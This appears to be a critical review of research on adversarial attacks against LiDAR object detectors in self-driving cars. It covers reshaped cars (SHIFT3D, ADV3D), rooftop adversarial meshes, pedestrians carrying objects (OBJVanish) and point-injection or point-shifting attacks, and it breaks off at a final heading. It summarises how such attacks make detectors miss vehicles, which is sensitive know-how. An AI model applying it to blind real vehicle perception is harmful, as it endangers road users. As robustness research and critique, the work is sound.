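The shape search lowered the coupe's average score by 0.289, about seven times as much as a random change of the same size to the shape code. The pose search lowered it by 0.175, a little over twice as much as a random pose. Changing the shape was therefore more effective within the limits set for each search, but those limits are not comparable because there is no way to convert a change in the shape code into metres of movement.

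An average score of 0.466 also means that the detector still found many of the reshaped coupes. Since no score exceeds 1, at least 23% of them must have scored above 0.3 to produce that average. Chen and colleagues conclude that all the generated inputs "reliably confuse" detectors, which is too strong if they mean that the detectors reliably miss them.

Higher accuracy on ordinary scans offered little protection. SST reached a bird's-eye-view AP of 90.0 for vehicles on Waymo's easier level, compared with 82.3 for PointPillars, but SHIFT3D still lowered SST's AUC for the coupe from 0.812 to 0.533, almost as large a fall as for PointPillars. The group trained these detectors for a 2023 paper, and newer ones may respond differently. *OBJVanish* (2025) tests several LiDAR detectors with other methods, including changing the strength of an object's echoes.

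### What the random shapes control for

To check that the results didn't depend on one exact code, Chen and colleagues made ten noisy copies of each reshaped car. The coupe's AUC rose only from 0.466 to 0.469. They describe the noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.01, as about 5% of the average move of 0.2. But if they added it separately to each of the code's 256 numbers, as is usual, its total length was about 0.01 × √256 = 0.16, or roughly 80% of the average move. The test would then have been much harsher than they describe.

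The result is good evidence against a fragile coincidence, but it casts doubt on the random shapes in the table. If noise of that length has almost no effect, most directions in the code may barely change the car. When the group later rebuilt real cars from their scans, they used only ten directions, those along which the codes of ShapeNet cars vary most. On average, a random direction puts only 10/256, or about 4%, of its squared length into any ten chosen directions.

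If those ten directions also account for most of the visible variation between cars, the random shapes looked much more like the originals than the reshaped cars did. The random shapes' higher scores would then be unsurprising, and an equally visible random change might lower the scores as much as the search did. A better control would use random shapes whose surfaces had moved as far, on average, as those of the reshaped cars.

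### New places and a second detector

The search makes each shape for one scene, so the shape might lower the detector's score only in that scene. To test this, Chen and colleagues placed each reshaped car in ten other scenes at random headings, and placed the original car in the same positions. They divided the area around the sensor into 10-metre squares and compared the average scores in each. The reshaped cars scored lower in every square that contained them. This is the best evidence that the shape itself lowers the scores, because the background and the way the beams hit the car changed with each placement.

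Shapes found with SST also lowered PointPillars' scores. The drop was 59% to 76% as large as the drop from shapes found with PointPillars itself, depending on the car. Something common to the two tests must partly explain this transfer, but it could be the training scans, the shape generator or the beam simulation rather than the detectors' features. Chen and colleagues report no test of whether shapes found with PointPillars transfer to SST.

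SHIFT3D also claims that poses transfer between detectors, but its own random controls do not support this. Averaged over the five cars, PointPillars scored 0.677 on the poses found with SST and 0.686 on random ones. Random poses lowered the score more for the coupe and beach wagon, and the SST poses were clearly more damaging only for the SUV (0.659 against 0.719). PointPillars does score lower on the SST poses than on the original positions, but almost any move of the permitted size also lowers its score.

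### Real cars with similar codes

A car generated from a code may not resemble any real vehicle. To look for real matches, Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for SHIFT3D*, estimated codes for 8,000 vehicles in the Waymo validation set from their LiDAR points. They used only the ten directions described above because searching over all 256 numbers often produced unrealistic shapes. For each reshaped car, they picked the real vehicle with the nearest code, inserted its reconstructed shape in the same pose and ran the detector. The detector gave these matches lower scores than it gave the original cars.

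The rule for accepting a match was loose. A real vehicle counted if

$$\|z_{\text{real}} - z_{\text{reshaped}}\| < \|z_{\text{reshaped}}\|$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the reshaped car's code to the all-zero code, towards which training pulls every code. A match therefore only had to be closer to the reshaped car's code than the all-zero code is. Two codes of the same length pass whenever the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. The rule excludes vehicles with unrelated codes, but a match can still be closer to the original car than to the reshaped one, in which case it may not share the change that lowered the score.

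The scores of the pictured matches vary widely. The sports car's match scores 0.82, much closer to the original's 0.91 than to the reshaped car's 0.04. The SUV's match scores 0.07, compared with 0.41 for the original and 0.00 for the reshaped car. The match scores 0.23 against the original's 0.62 for the convertible, 0.40 against 0.50 for the beach wagon, and 0.33 against 0.60 for the coupe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some matches look quite different from the reshaped cars, especially in the first columns of their picture, which show the sports car and SUV. If the SUV's match doesn't look like the reshaped SUV, we can learn little from its low score about the shape they were supposed to share.

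SHIFT3D attributes the poor matches either to a retrieval set that is too small or not diverse enough, or to reshaped cars that fall outside the range of real ones. It counts the second possibility as an advantage, because the search can then expose failures that no existing dataset contains. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to find weaknesses early, but it is weaker if the matches are meant to confirm that the described features cause trouble on real cars.

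The comparison is also missing a curve for randomly chosen real vehicles, reconstructed and inserted in the same way as the matches. The five originals are clean computer models, while the matches come from partial scans in which the far side of the vehicle had to be guessed. So nearly every reconstructed vehicle might score lower than the originals, whether or not it resembles a reshaped car.

### Fine-tuning on the reshaped cars

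If the failures come from missing training examples, adding them should help. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues trained PointPillars for one more pass, at a very low learning rate, on 2,000 scenes containing reshaped cars. They tested it on 500 other scenes with cars derived from the same five originals. AUC rose from 0.482 to 0.514 for the reshaped cars and from 0.751 to 0.774 for the unaltered ones.

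Most of that improvement was not specific to the reshaped cars. The gap between the two groups shrank only from 0.269 to 0.260, about 3%, though a longer training run might have closed more of it. The detector may mainly have learned to recognise inserted cars in general, which lack some of the irregularities of real scans. Training on the same number of scenes with unaltered inserted cars would test this, but the study has no such comparison. On ordinary Waymo scans, bird's-eye-view AP barely changed, rising from 82.3 to 82.6. SHIFT3D claims only that the extra training did no significant harm there and that any benefit was small.

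### Is a low chassis the cause?

Chen and colleagues interpret their results as showing that "vehicles presenting with lower chassis will very often fool the 3D detector". They base this on pictures of the reshaped cars and report no count. "Chassis" here seems to mean the whole body, but it could also refer to the gap between the floor and the road, which affects how many beams pass underneath.

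SHIFT3D pictures five reshaped cars with descriptions. The sports car and the convertible have a "lower chassis", the beach wagon and the coupe have a "shorter chassis", and the SUV has a "smaller windshield". The two low cars also have changed fronts, one square and the other round. The supplement shows 50 more shapes, chosen at random, and describes most of them as semantically meaningful, but it doesn't count how many are low.

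The five pictured cars are also unusually successful examples of the attack. Their scores average 0.10, while the average for all reshaped cars is between 0.39 and 0.51, depending on the model. A pattern among these five may not hold for the typical reshaped car.

If a full count showed that most of the cars that fooled the detector were low, it would follow that the search often lowers cars. To learn how often low cars fool the detector, a researcher would also need to count the low cars that the detector finds, and the search doesn't record those.

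The original cars provide a little evidence against the claim. A sports car normally sits much lower than an SUV, yet PointPillars gave them nearly identical average scores, 0.756 and 0.755. SST scored the sports car higher, at 0.817 against 0.743. The convertible did score lower than the others on both detectors, but it also lacks a solid roof. Chen and colleagues don't report the cars' heights, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary differences in height have little effect by themselves. The claim could still be true if the reshaped cars are lower than any normal car, or if low height matters only in combination with something else, such as a square front.

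Point count is another possible explanation. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes rare objects, which have too few training examples, from hard ones, which return too little information. More training data can help only with the rare objects. To separate the two groups, Jiang and colleagues discard objects with 200 points or fewer and objects at least 50 metres away. Chen and colleagues placed their cars within 50 metres and required at least 300 points on each, so the cars began within both limits.

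However, SHIFT3D states the 300-point minimum as a rule for inserting cars, and its published procedure checks only for overlap and contact with the ground after each step of the search. A car that started with 310 points could have finished with fewer than 300 as the search lowered its roof. The change is unlikely to have removed most of a car's points, but the paper does not report the counts before and after, so part of the fall in score may come from having fewer points.

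A simple, direct test would be to take the original sports car, reduce only its height, and compare the scores at several heights with the same number of points each time. Chen and colleagues present the patterns as "concrete candidates for proactive model improvements", and they are useful as candidates because an engineer could test "low chassis" in this way.

### Is a crowded position the cause?

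In the pose search, Chen and colleagues observe that the detector tends to fail when the car is close to or partly behind trees, bushes, fences or other vehicles. This observation also comes from looking at pictures. In the six cases shown in the supplement, the score starts between 0.75 and 0.95 and falls to between 0.04 and 0.06, although the average score after a pose search is much higher, from 0.49 to 0.65.

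SHIFT3D doesn't report how many of the bad poses were near other objects, or how many random poses were. The count for random poses matters because the cars could be placed off the road, and a car moved four metres at random will often end up beside a hedge. A hedge may also hide part of the car. The 300-point rule was supposed to exclude heavily hidden cars, but it can do so only if it applies to the final pose, and the search procedure doesn't list a check for this.

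The poses that were bad for SST were, on average, hardly worse than random for PointPillars. Yet a car should be difficult for both detectors if most of its points are hidden, or if it stands so close to a bush that their points run together. Simple occlusion therefore can't be the main reason for the failures on SST, and a general inability to separate cars from bushes is doubtful too. The failures may depend on finer details that differ between detectors, such as which grid cells contain the car's points. The noise test covered only the shapes, so a researcher could check this by moving each car a few centimetres.

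### What the generator and the simulation leave out

The searches start from five passenger cars, and the penalty keeps them near those starting points, so they are unlikely to reach the rarest vehicles on the road. Jiang and colleagues used the features inside a detector to estimate how unusual each vehicle in the Waymo data was. The rarest included trucks, flatbed trailers and parts such as loading ramps. Even with all the labels available for training, their detector's AP was 0.602 for vehicles longer than seven metres, compared with 0.900 for those between three and seven. SHIFT3D does not measure this weakness, which may matter more in practice than failures on oddly shaped cars.

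The generator's training data also limit which shapes the search can include. Park and colleagues kept only the outer shell of each model and discarded models with too many open surfaces. They also attribute some of the network's failed reconstructions to a lack of training data. The search will therefore leave out an open door, a dented wing or a ladder on the roof unless similar shapes were common in ShapeNet. Thin parts such as aerials may also disappear because they can fall between the samples along a beam.

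The closed shell also has no glass, so the simulation treats a windshield exactly like a metal panel. On a real car, some lidar pulses pass through the glass and return from the interior, and others never come back. The "smaller windshield" on the reshaped SUV is therefore only a smaller sloping surface in the simulation. A real SUV with a small windshield would produce a different pattern of points and could get a different score from the detector.

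Such details can change a detector's output. In *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, Manivasagam (2023) built virtual copies of recorded motorway scenes and compared a detector's boxes on the simulated and real scans. He measured their agreement as an AP, treating the boxes from the real scan as correct. Agreement was 0.77 when the vehicles came from real LiDAR data and 0.68 when artists had modelled them by computer. Correcting the distances of simulated points raised agreement from 0.77 to 0.88, and removing the points for pulses that had not returned in reality then raised it to 0.93.

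These figures cover entire simulated scenes. Chen and colleagues simulate only one car in a real scan, so their errors may be smaller. They acknowledge that their simulation ignores lost pulses. Their unaltered virtual cars control for flaws common to all virtual cars, but not for flaws that vary with shape. For example, a low, sloping bonnet meets the beams at a shallow angle, so real pulses are more likely to be lost, but the simulation returns all of them. A real car with that bonnet might be harder to detect than the virtual one because it returns fewer points, or easier because its points look more like the training data.

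## Other searches for shapes that detectors miss

Some searches before SHIFT3D could produce almost any solid shape, not only cars. They also fooled detectors, but their results are much harder to describe.

### Free-form objects

One of the earliest of these objects started as a cube. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) represented its surface as a mesh of flat triangles and let a search move each corner point (vertex) separately. Penalties for large or uneven moves kept the surface fairly smooth.

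Cao and colleagues targeted Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo sorted points into vertical columns, much as PointPillars does, but summarised each column with eight predefined features, such as the height of its highest point. They tested their objects at 45 combinations of position and heading. Apollo missed an object 50 centimetres across in 71% of them and one 75 centimetres across in 51%. For objects of the same sizes found by a black-box search, which kept the best of many random variations, the miss rates were 62% and 36%.

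They also printed an object and drove past it in a real car fitted with a LiDAR. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames, but it also missed a plain box in 6 of 18.

Missing any kind of obstacle is dangerous. But Apollo's failure to find the lump reveals little about what the network had learned about cars, pedestrians or any other named class, because the lump belongs to none of them.

### An object on the roof

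*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (Tu, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for a mesh that hides a car from the detector when placed on its roof. The mesh began as a flattened sphere about 1.4 metres across, and a single shape had to work on all the cars in KITTI. The search minimised the same loss that SHIFT3D uses. It succeeded on a car if the detector found the car without the mesh, at an IoU of 0.7 seen from above, but missed it with the mesh in place.

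The main target was PIXOR, a detector that sorts points into voxels and draws its boxes on the ground plane. One version records only whether each voxel is occupied, and another records how densely points fill it.

| Detector tested | Shape found with the same detector | Shape found with PIXOR | Shape found with PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR (occupancy) | 77.3% | 77.3% | 54.9% |
| PIXOR (density) | 80.9% | 66.0% | 38.4% |
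| PointPillars | 57.5% | 8.2% | 57.5% |
| PointRCNN | 32.3% | 20.1% | 28.4% |

Tu and colleagues suggest that PointRCNN does best because it proposes a box from every point on the car. A nearby car has many points, and the object would have to suppress all of their proposals. This fits the object's success rate, which was close to zero near the sensor and rose with distance. If they are right, PointRCNN's advantage comes from the number of proposals it makes, not from what it has learned about cars.

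How a detector encodes the points also matters. When Tu and colleagues gave PIXOR the pillar features of PointPillars and left its backbone unchanged, it became much harder to fool. But which designs hold up best depends on the kind of change. Chandorkar and colleagues found that pillar detectors withstood small movements of existing points well but were vulnerable to added points, which a rooftop object also introduces. They blame this vulnerability on the coarseness of the pillars.

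Tu and colleagues trained PIXOR twice from different random starts. The shape found with the first network hid 53.9% of cars from the second, and the shape found with the second hid 73.5% from the first. Both networks had evidently learned much the same weakness, so a quirk of one trained network can't explain the results. PointPillars mostly lacked this weakness, as the table shows.

### What a plain sphere does

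Tu and colleagues report that the original sphere had little effect on detection, which suggests that optimising its shape made the difference. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on five detectors in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, with mixed results. They measured the relative fall in mAP, so their percentages are not comparable with the ones above. The plain sphere lowered PointPillars' 3D mAP by 26.3%, and a shape optimised by Tu and colleagues' method lowered it by 36.3%. On PV-RCNN, which combines voxels with features from individual points, the sphere did more damage than the optimised shape (21.5% against 7.0%). Shapes optimised with an improved loss did more damage than the sphere on all five detectors.

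The scoring probably explains much of the disagreement about the sphere. Tu and colleagues scored boxes from above, where height doesn't count. Cheng and colleagues also found a small effect by that measure, 7.1% for PointPillars and 1.3% for SECOND. If a detector includes the sphere in the box for a 1.5-metre-high car, making the box 2.2 metres high, the 3D IoU falls to 0.68 and the car counts as missed. Some of the "hidden" cars in the 3D results may therefore have been detected with boxes that are too tall, and a planner would still brake for those.

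Tu and colleagues also tested objects that people carry on car roofs. An unaltered canoe hid 26.9% of cars from PIXOR, a couch 23.3% and a chair 14.1%. They then used a search to rotate each object and move its vertices by up to three centimetres. This raised the share of hidden cars to 59.5% for the canoe, 68.6% for the couch and 23.3% for the chair. A separate network that classifies 3D shapes still classified the altered objects correctly.

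An engineer can look for a systematic failure such as "cars with a canoe on the roof" in recorded data. The additional misses after the search can be described only by an angle and some vertex positions, and nearly all of the result for the free-form lump consists of such misses. That result also doesn't identify a property of cars, because the cars themselves don't change. Their only new describable property is that they have something on the roof, and the plain sphere tests that directly.

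### How local is the evidence for a car?

There is a case for taking the lump more seriously, because too little information cannot explain the detector's failure. In the simulation, Tu and colleagues added the lump's points and kept all of the car's own, including those from the doors, bonnet and wheels, yet the detector stopped reporting a car. Something about the points above the roof outweighed everything below it. A person looking at the same scan would presumably still see the car.

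*Adversarial 3D Virtual Patches using Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that disturbing a small, well-chosen part of a vehicle's box can hide the vehicle about as often as an earlier attack that disturbed a much larger region. An object that a detector misses still blocks laser beams and leaves an empty region, or shadow, behind it. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) presents a method that finds missed objects from these shadows, so the scan contains evidence that the detector does not use.

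These results suggest that detectors weigh the evidence badly, but the fault could lie in the representation or in the read-out. The lump is at the centre of the car, where the anchor that fits the car is also centred. In PointPillars, the roof and the lump also share columns, and since the network keeps only the largest value of each feature in each column, the lump's values can replace the roof's. Tu and colleagues looked only at inputs and outputs, so they can't tell whether the fault is in the representation or the read-out.

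The word "local" also needs some care when the object is 1.4 metres across, which is most of the width of a car. An attack does not always need an optimised shape. In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for harmful positions instead of shapes, and misled detectors with arbitrary reflective objects, including some carried by drones.

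### Searching among vehicles

*ADV3D* (Sarva, Wang and colleagues, 2023) went back to changing the vehicle itself. The researchers, at the self-driving company Waabi, wanted shapes that could plausibly be on the road, so they built the search space from computer models of sedans, sports cars, SUVs, vans and pickup trucks.

For each vehicle, they computed the signed distance to its surface at every point of a grid with 100 points along each side. This turns the vehicle into a list of a million numbers, Φ. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which these lists vary most around their average. With the average written as Φ₀ and the three most important directions as w₁, w₂ and w₃, a new vehicle is

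$$\Phi(z) = \Phi_0 + z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + z_3 w_3$$

and its surface lies where Φ(z) is zero. Two more numbers stretch the width and length by factors between 0.8 and 1.3. The search therefore has five numbers to choose, compared with 256 in SHIFT3D. Sarva and colleagues found that additional components captured finer details but made the blended shapes less realistic.

They kept each z between the smallest and largest value found among the real models. This excludes extreme values but not odd combinations. Suppose z₁ measured length and z₂ height, and the library held only short, low cars at (−1, −1) and long, tall vans at (1, 1). The limits would also allow a long, low vehicle at (1, −1), which resembles nothing in the library. One of the shapes that caused trouble was a short, wide truck, which Sarva and colleagues call uncommon.

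Each trial requires a simulated drive, so the search can afford only about a hundred. It uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any untried code, the model gives a predicted cost m(z) and an uncertainty s(z), and the search next tries the code with the highest

$$m(z) + s(z)$$

A code with a predicted cost of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.3 would be tried before one with 0.6 and 0.1. The cost combines detection errors, errors in predicting where other vehicles will go, and uncomfortable planned maneuvers, such as sudden braking. It covers all nearby vehicles, not only the reshaped one.

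### Closed loop and open loop

In an open-loop test, the self-driving vehicle follows the path from the original recording, whatever its detector finds. In a closed-loop test, it follows its own plans. If it brakes for a false alarm or fails to slow for a missed car, it takes its next scan from a different place.

Sarva and colleagues searched for shapes in both open and closed loop on 100 highway scenarios, reshaping the nearest vehicle ahead, and then tested all the shapes in closed loop. AP fell from 88.2 with the original vehicles to 80.1 with the shapes found in closed loop. It was 88.3 with the shapes found in open loop, so on average those shapes did not harm detection. A second driving system, which predicts occupied space instead of boxes, showed the same pattern, with corresponding scores of 83.1, 78.8 and 85.7.

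This makes it harder to treat a failure as a property of the shape. The open-loop search seems to have found shapes that caused errors from one particular series of viewpoints. A shape that was hard to detect in general should remain hard to detect when the self-driving vehicle takes a slightly different path.

The average leaves out a good deal, though. In ten scenarios, Sarva and colleagues ran a search aimed only at detection and reported the worst of three attempts. AP fell from 88.7 to 69.6 with shapes found in closed loop, and to 80.4 with shapes found in open loop. After the change of path, the open-loop shapes therefore caused a drop about 43% as large as the closed-loop shapes did. In a single scenario where the other vehicles could react, AP fell from 98.7 to 52.1 with the closed-loop shape and to 59.3 with the open-loop one, a drop about 85% as large. The headline result may partly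 reflect the mixed cost, because an open-loop search can also raise that cost by causing bad predictions and plans. In these scenarios, shape affects detection, but the size of the effect depends on the approach.

The AP figures also reflect occlusion, not just shape, because they cover every vehicle in the scene and a reshaped vehicle can block the view of others. Sarva and colleagues show examples in which occlusion caused the missed detections. A detector may miss a car with a normal shape because a bulky truck hides it. Measuring recall for the reshaped vehicles alone would avoid this problem.

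### What each space can contain

The searches differ in how plausible their shapes are and how easily a person can name the result. They also leave out different things.

| Space | Plausibility | Can a person name the failure? | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free vertices | Low, even with smoothness penalties | Seldom, apart from where the object stands | Shapes with holes or separate parts, if the mesh starts as a sphere |
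| Principal components | Usually good, with some odd combinations | Partly, as size and body type | Fine details, damage and loads |
| Learned latent codes | Usually good close to the original car | Only after looking at the shapes | Vehicles unlike those in the training library |
| Models of real objects | High | Yes | Anything missing from the collection |
| Text-to-3D generators | Depends on the generator | Yes, by the text prompt | What the prompts or the generator leave out |

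Letting vertices move freely allows the widest range of shapes, but a larger range is harder to search. In one scenario, Sarva and colleagues moved the vertices of an average vehicle by up to 20 centimetres and AP stayed at 98.7. AP fell to 46.6, close to the 50.3 that their own method reached, only when they allowed moves of a metre, and by then the object no longer looked like a vehicle. Sarva and colleagues suspect that their black-box search couldn't handle so many coordinates, and Tu and colleagues had a much larger effect with three-centimetre changes to a canoe, so the 20-centimetre result doesn't show that detectors tolerate any change of that size. Cheng and colleagues add that the usual limits on size and smoothness don't ensure that an object could physically exist.

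*OBJVanish*, whose controlled study of pedestrians is covered in the next section, searches over descriptions such as "a person holding an umbrella" and lets a generator build the shape, so each shape it finds comes with a description. Averaged over six detectors, 87.7% of the pedestrians found by the search were missed, but so were 71.0% of those generated from random prompts in the same list. Most of the failures therefore come from pedestrians carrying things in general. That is a more useful finding than one strange shape, provided that the generated figures still look like people and enough of the body remains visible. The generator also fills in many details that the prompt leaves open, and these may account for some of the misses.

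To check the simulation, *OBJVanish* used 13 real objects and people walking outdoors. With a 128-beam scanner, the attack succeeded 81.6% to 90.6% of the time, depending on the detector. With 32 beams, the range rose to 90.6% to 96.2%, so sparse points account for some of the misses. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), which attacks both sensors at once, reports success in 18 of 19 and 14 of 16 physical trials in which the systems had detected the harmless version. These tests make it unlikely that the misses are purely an artefact of simulation, but they don't identify the feature that caused them, because a printed shape is as hard to describe as a virtual one.

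Newer generators may widen the choice of realistic shapes. *GenAssets* (2026) learns a latent space of road objects from driving recordings and can generate an object given a class or a single image. It uses these objects to improve a detector, but a search could use the same space to look for failures, including failures on vehicles missing from hand-made libraries.

For now, a plain collection of vehicle models may be the most informative space to search. In the scenario just described, Sarva and colleagues also tried all 746 vehicles in their library, and the most damaging one lowered AP to 52.7, almost as far as the optimised shape. This took over seven times as much computing, but it produced a result for every vehicle, including those that caused no trouble. Sarva and colleagues report only the worst result, but the full set could be used to check whether AP falls as a vehicle's height,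 its length or the number of other cars it hides increases.

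## Changing one property of the LiDAR scene at a time

SHIFT3D searched for cars that fool the detector, so its results can't show how often low cars fool it or which of a reshaped car's many changes mattered. Any search for the worst case has the same limits.

An experiment on a named factor avoids both problems. The researcher chooses a property before seeing any scores, changes it in every scene, leaves everything else alone and compares the detection rates. Let x_i be a scene and x_i^a the same scene after change a, and let d be 1 if the detector finds the object and 0 if it misses it. The average effect of the change over N scenes is

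$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[d(x_i^{a}) - d(x_i)\big]$$

Objects that the detector still finds are as informative as those it misses, because they can show that the changed property makes no difference to detection.

Changing only one property of a LiDAR scene is hard. Giving a pedestrian an umbrella is a single change to a 3D model, but in the scan the umbrella adds points of its own and blocks beams that would have reached the person.

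### Pedestrians with one thing changed

Besides searching over text prompts, *OBJVanish* placed 3D models of pedestrians in three street scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and scanned them with a simulated LiDAR. It then changed one factor at a time: the body's topology, its connectivity, the strength of its echoes, or whether the person had objects such as boxes and umbrellas. Topology and connectivity both refer to the body's structure, which the experiment altered by masking the model to imitate different kinds of occlusion. The table gives the percentage of pedestrians that each detector found in the first scene.

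| Pedestrian | PointRCNN | IA-SSD | SAFDNet | VoxelNeXt | HEDNet | PDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.6 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 87.0 | 81.3 |
| Topology changed | 52.1 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 81.0 |
| Connectivity changed | 82.4 | 70.8 | 83.3 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 67.0 |
| Echo strength changed | 73.6 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 69.5 |
| With objects | 37.6 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 26.2 | 30.1 | 21.1 |

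The change in echo strength is the easiest to interpret because it leaves every point where it was. All six detectors found fewer pedestrians, so they must use echo strength as well as geometry. The smallest drop in any of the three scenes was 5.9 percentage points, although *OBJVanish* describes some detectors as unaffected by such changes. The size of the effect on real clothing is uncertain because the echoes are simulated.

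The effect of changing the topology depended on the detector's design. IA-SSD and PointRCNN, which process individual points, missed far more pedestrians, while the other four, which sort points into voxels, lost between 0.2 and 7.4 percentage points. The pattern was the same in the other two scenes. IA-SSD fell to 15.9% and 26.1% there, and VoxelNeXt never changed by more than 0.2 points.

A lack of information in the scans does not explain why IA-SSD missed altered pedestrians, because VoxelNeXt found almost as many of them as of the unaltered ones.

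The split probably arises because the two designs condense the point cloud differently. Suppose a voxel contains four points at heights of 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.06 metres, which average 1.03. If masking removes the second and fourth, the average falls only to 1.02, so a network that starts from voxel averages receives nearly the same input. Point-based detectors instead thin the cloud in stages and compute features from the neighbours of the points they keep. IA-SSD learns which foreground points to keep (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*). If it discards most of an altered pedestrian's points, no later layer can recover them. Counting how many of the pedestrian's points remain after each stage would show whether this happens.

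Missing points alone probably don't explain PointRCNN's result. In *Robo3D*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023) simulated bad weather and sensor faults on public driving data and compared detectors with a version of CenterPoint. On KITTI, PointRCNN's shortfall from perfect accuracy was 82.5% of CenterPoint's when the simulated sensor had fewer beams and points, and 100.9% when interference had scattered some of the points. PointRCNN therefore copes relatively well with sparse scans, at least when points are missing throughout the scene.

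Voxel detectors don't tolerate all structural changes. The change in connectivity lowered PDV's score by 14.3 points and PointRCNN's by only 7.2. The topology result is a good reason to examine how point-based detectors select points, but the study included only two of them, too few to establish a rule.

### Does a carried object only hide the person?

Objects lowered the performance of all six detectors by similar amounts, between 52 and 60 percentage points in the first scene. *OBJVanish* attributes this to how much objects change the distribution of the points. That explanation covers two different causes. The object may block the beams, leaving too little of the person to detect, or enough of the person may remain but the detector fails to recognise a person joined to a box.

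The uniformity of the drop fits occlusion, which would affect every design. It also fits a shortage of people with large objects in the training data, which would affect every design too. A simulator makes it easy to separate the two:

| Scan | Points on the person | Object's points |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | All | Absent |
| Hidden part removed | Only those the object would leave visible | Absent |
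| Object added without blocking beams | All | Present |
| Person with object | Only those the object leaves visible | Present |

If removing the hidden part caused most of the misses by itself, the experiment would mainly have measured occlusion, whereas if adding the object's points did, it would have found a failure of recognition. Tu and colleagues' rooftop object comes close to testing addition alone, since the simulation kept all of the car's own points and the detector still missed many cars. *OBJVanish* doesn't test the two changes separately for pedestrians, so its largest effect is also the hardest to interpret.

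Scoring could add to the effect. If a detector draws one box around a person and a trolley, the box may overlap the person's true box too little to count as a correct detection.

### Missing points and badly fitting boxes

Benchmarks of common corruptions can help distinguish failures caused by missing input from failures of recognition, because they include both missing points and deformed objects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, applied 25 corruptions to KITTI scans, each at five levels of severity, and tested eight detectors. The table shows averages over the detectors and severities. The first two columns of figures give the fall for cars in percentage points, and the last two give shares of all predicted boxes.

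| Change | Fall in AP | Fall in recall | Right class, poor fit | Touching no labelled object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.8% | 46.0% |
| Random points deleted from the scan | 0.7 | 1.0 | 10.2% | 45.4% |
| Patches cut out of objects | 15.5 | 19.4 | 11.2% | 51.4% |
| Objects slanted (shear) | 39.7 | 23.0 | 24.4% | 46.0% |
| Objects bent (free-form deformation) | 34.9 | 18.5 | 21.6% | 46.2% |

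Slanting a car lowers AP more than twice as much as cutting patches out of it. The recall figures are much closer, and the last two columns suggest a reason. The detectors placed no more boxes in empty places when cars were slanted than when they were unaltered, but the share of boxes that landed on an object and fitted it badly more than doubled. The detectors evidently still recognised many slanted cars as cars but misjudged their outlines. Some of that error is unavoidable, because no upright rectangular box fits a slanted car well.

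Cutting out patches barely raised the share of badly fitting boxes, but it raised the share of boxes touching no object by more than five percentage points. Losing points therefore seems to have made the detectors miss some objects altogether, whereas deformation mostly made their boxes less accurate.

Poor box fit can't explain SHIFT3D's results with reshaped cars, because Chen and colleagues accepted any box within five metres and the scores still fell. But they searched for shapes that lowered the score. Li and colleagues deformed cars without using a detector to choose the shapes, and in that case a change of shape seems to make detectors miss a car much less often than one would infer from AP alone.

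### Adding, removing and shifting points

The study by Chandorkar and colleagues falls between a factor experiment and a search. They compared different kinds of change to the points, but in most cases they used an attack with access to the detector to choose the details. The results therefore estimate how bad each kind of change can be, not its average effect.

Three of the five attacks add, remove or shift points to lower the detector's confidence. The fourth weakens the internal features that contribute most to detection and strengthens those that contribute least. The fifth, LiDAttack, is a black-box search that limits its changes to make them hard to notice. The table gives the percentage by which each attack reduced AP for cars on nuScenes.

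| Detector | Cells | Head | Added | Removed | Shifted | Feature attack | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Pillars | Anchors | 85.4 | 25.9 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PillarNeSt | Pillars | Centre heat map | 32.2 | 24.6 | 20.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint | Voxels | Centre heat map | 3.9 | 15.1 | 65.5 | 16.6 | −0.1 |
| FocalFormer3D | Voxels | Transformer | 7.8 | 20.6 | 38.9 | 17.5 | 0.3 |

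Shifting points hurt the voxel detectors even more on Waymo. AP for cars fell by 91.0% for CenterPoint and 88.5% for FocalFormer3D, compared with 18.6% for PillarNeSt and 9.4% for PointPillars. The attack worked about as well on objects within 20 metres as on distant ones. Nearby objects return many points, so sparse input can't be the main cause of the failures.

These results show that accurate detectors can depend heavily on the exact positions of points. Chandorkar and colleagues explain the results with a much more specific claim, that detectors memorise shapes and densities, but several features of the study make this claim hard to support.

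To make the comparison fair, Chandorkar and colleagues included at least one attack suited to each detector. They chose added points as a threat to pillar-based detectors and shifted points as a threat to voxel-based ones, and each type was hurt most by the attack chosen for it. This confirms that the attacks suit those designs, which would be true whether or not the networks had memorised anything. They also expected removing points to be especially hard on detectors such as CenterPoint, but CenterPoint had the smallest loss of the four.

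The detectors also differ in several parts at once. PointPillars and CenterPoint have different cells and different heads, so the contrast between 10.0% and 65.5% can't be attributed to either difference alone. PillarNeSt and CenterPoint make a better comparison because both use a centre heat map. Shifted points still hurt CenterPoint much more (65.5% against 20.2%), and added points hurt PillarNeSt more (32.2% against 3.9%). The difference in cells is therefore a plausible cause, although PillarNeSt also has a different backbone, which its developers first trained on images.

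The results for PillarNeSt and PointPillars also weaken the study's claim that detectors without anchors are less robust. PillarNeSt has no anchors and lost the least AP under the feature attack. PointPillars, the only detector with anchors, had the largest loss in the table.

### Simpler explanations for the pattern

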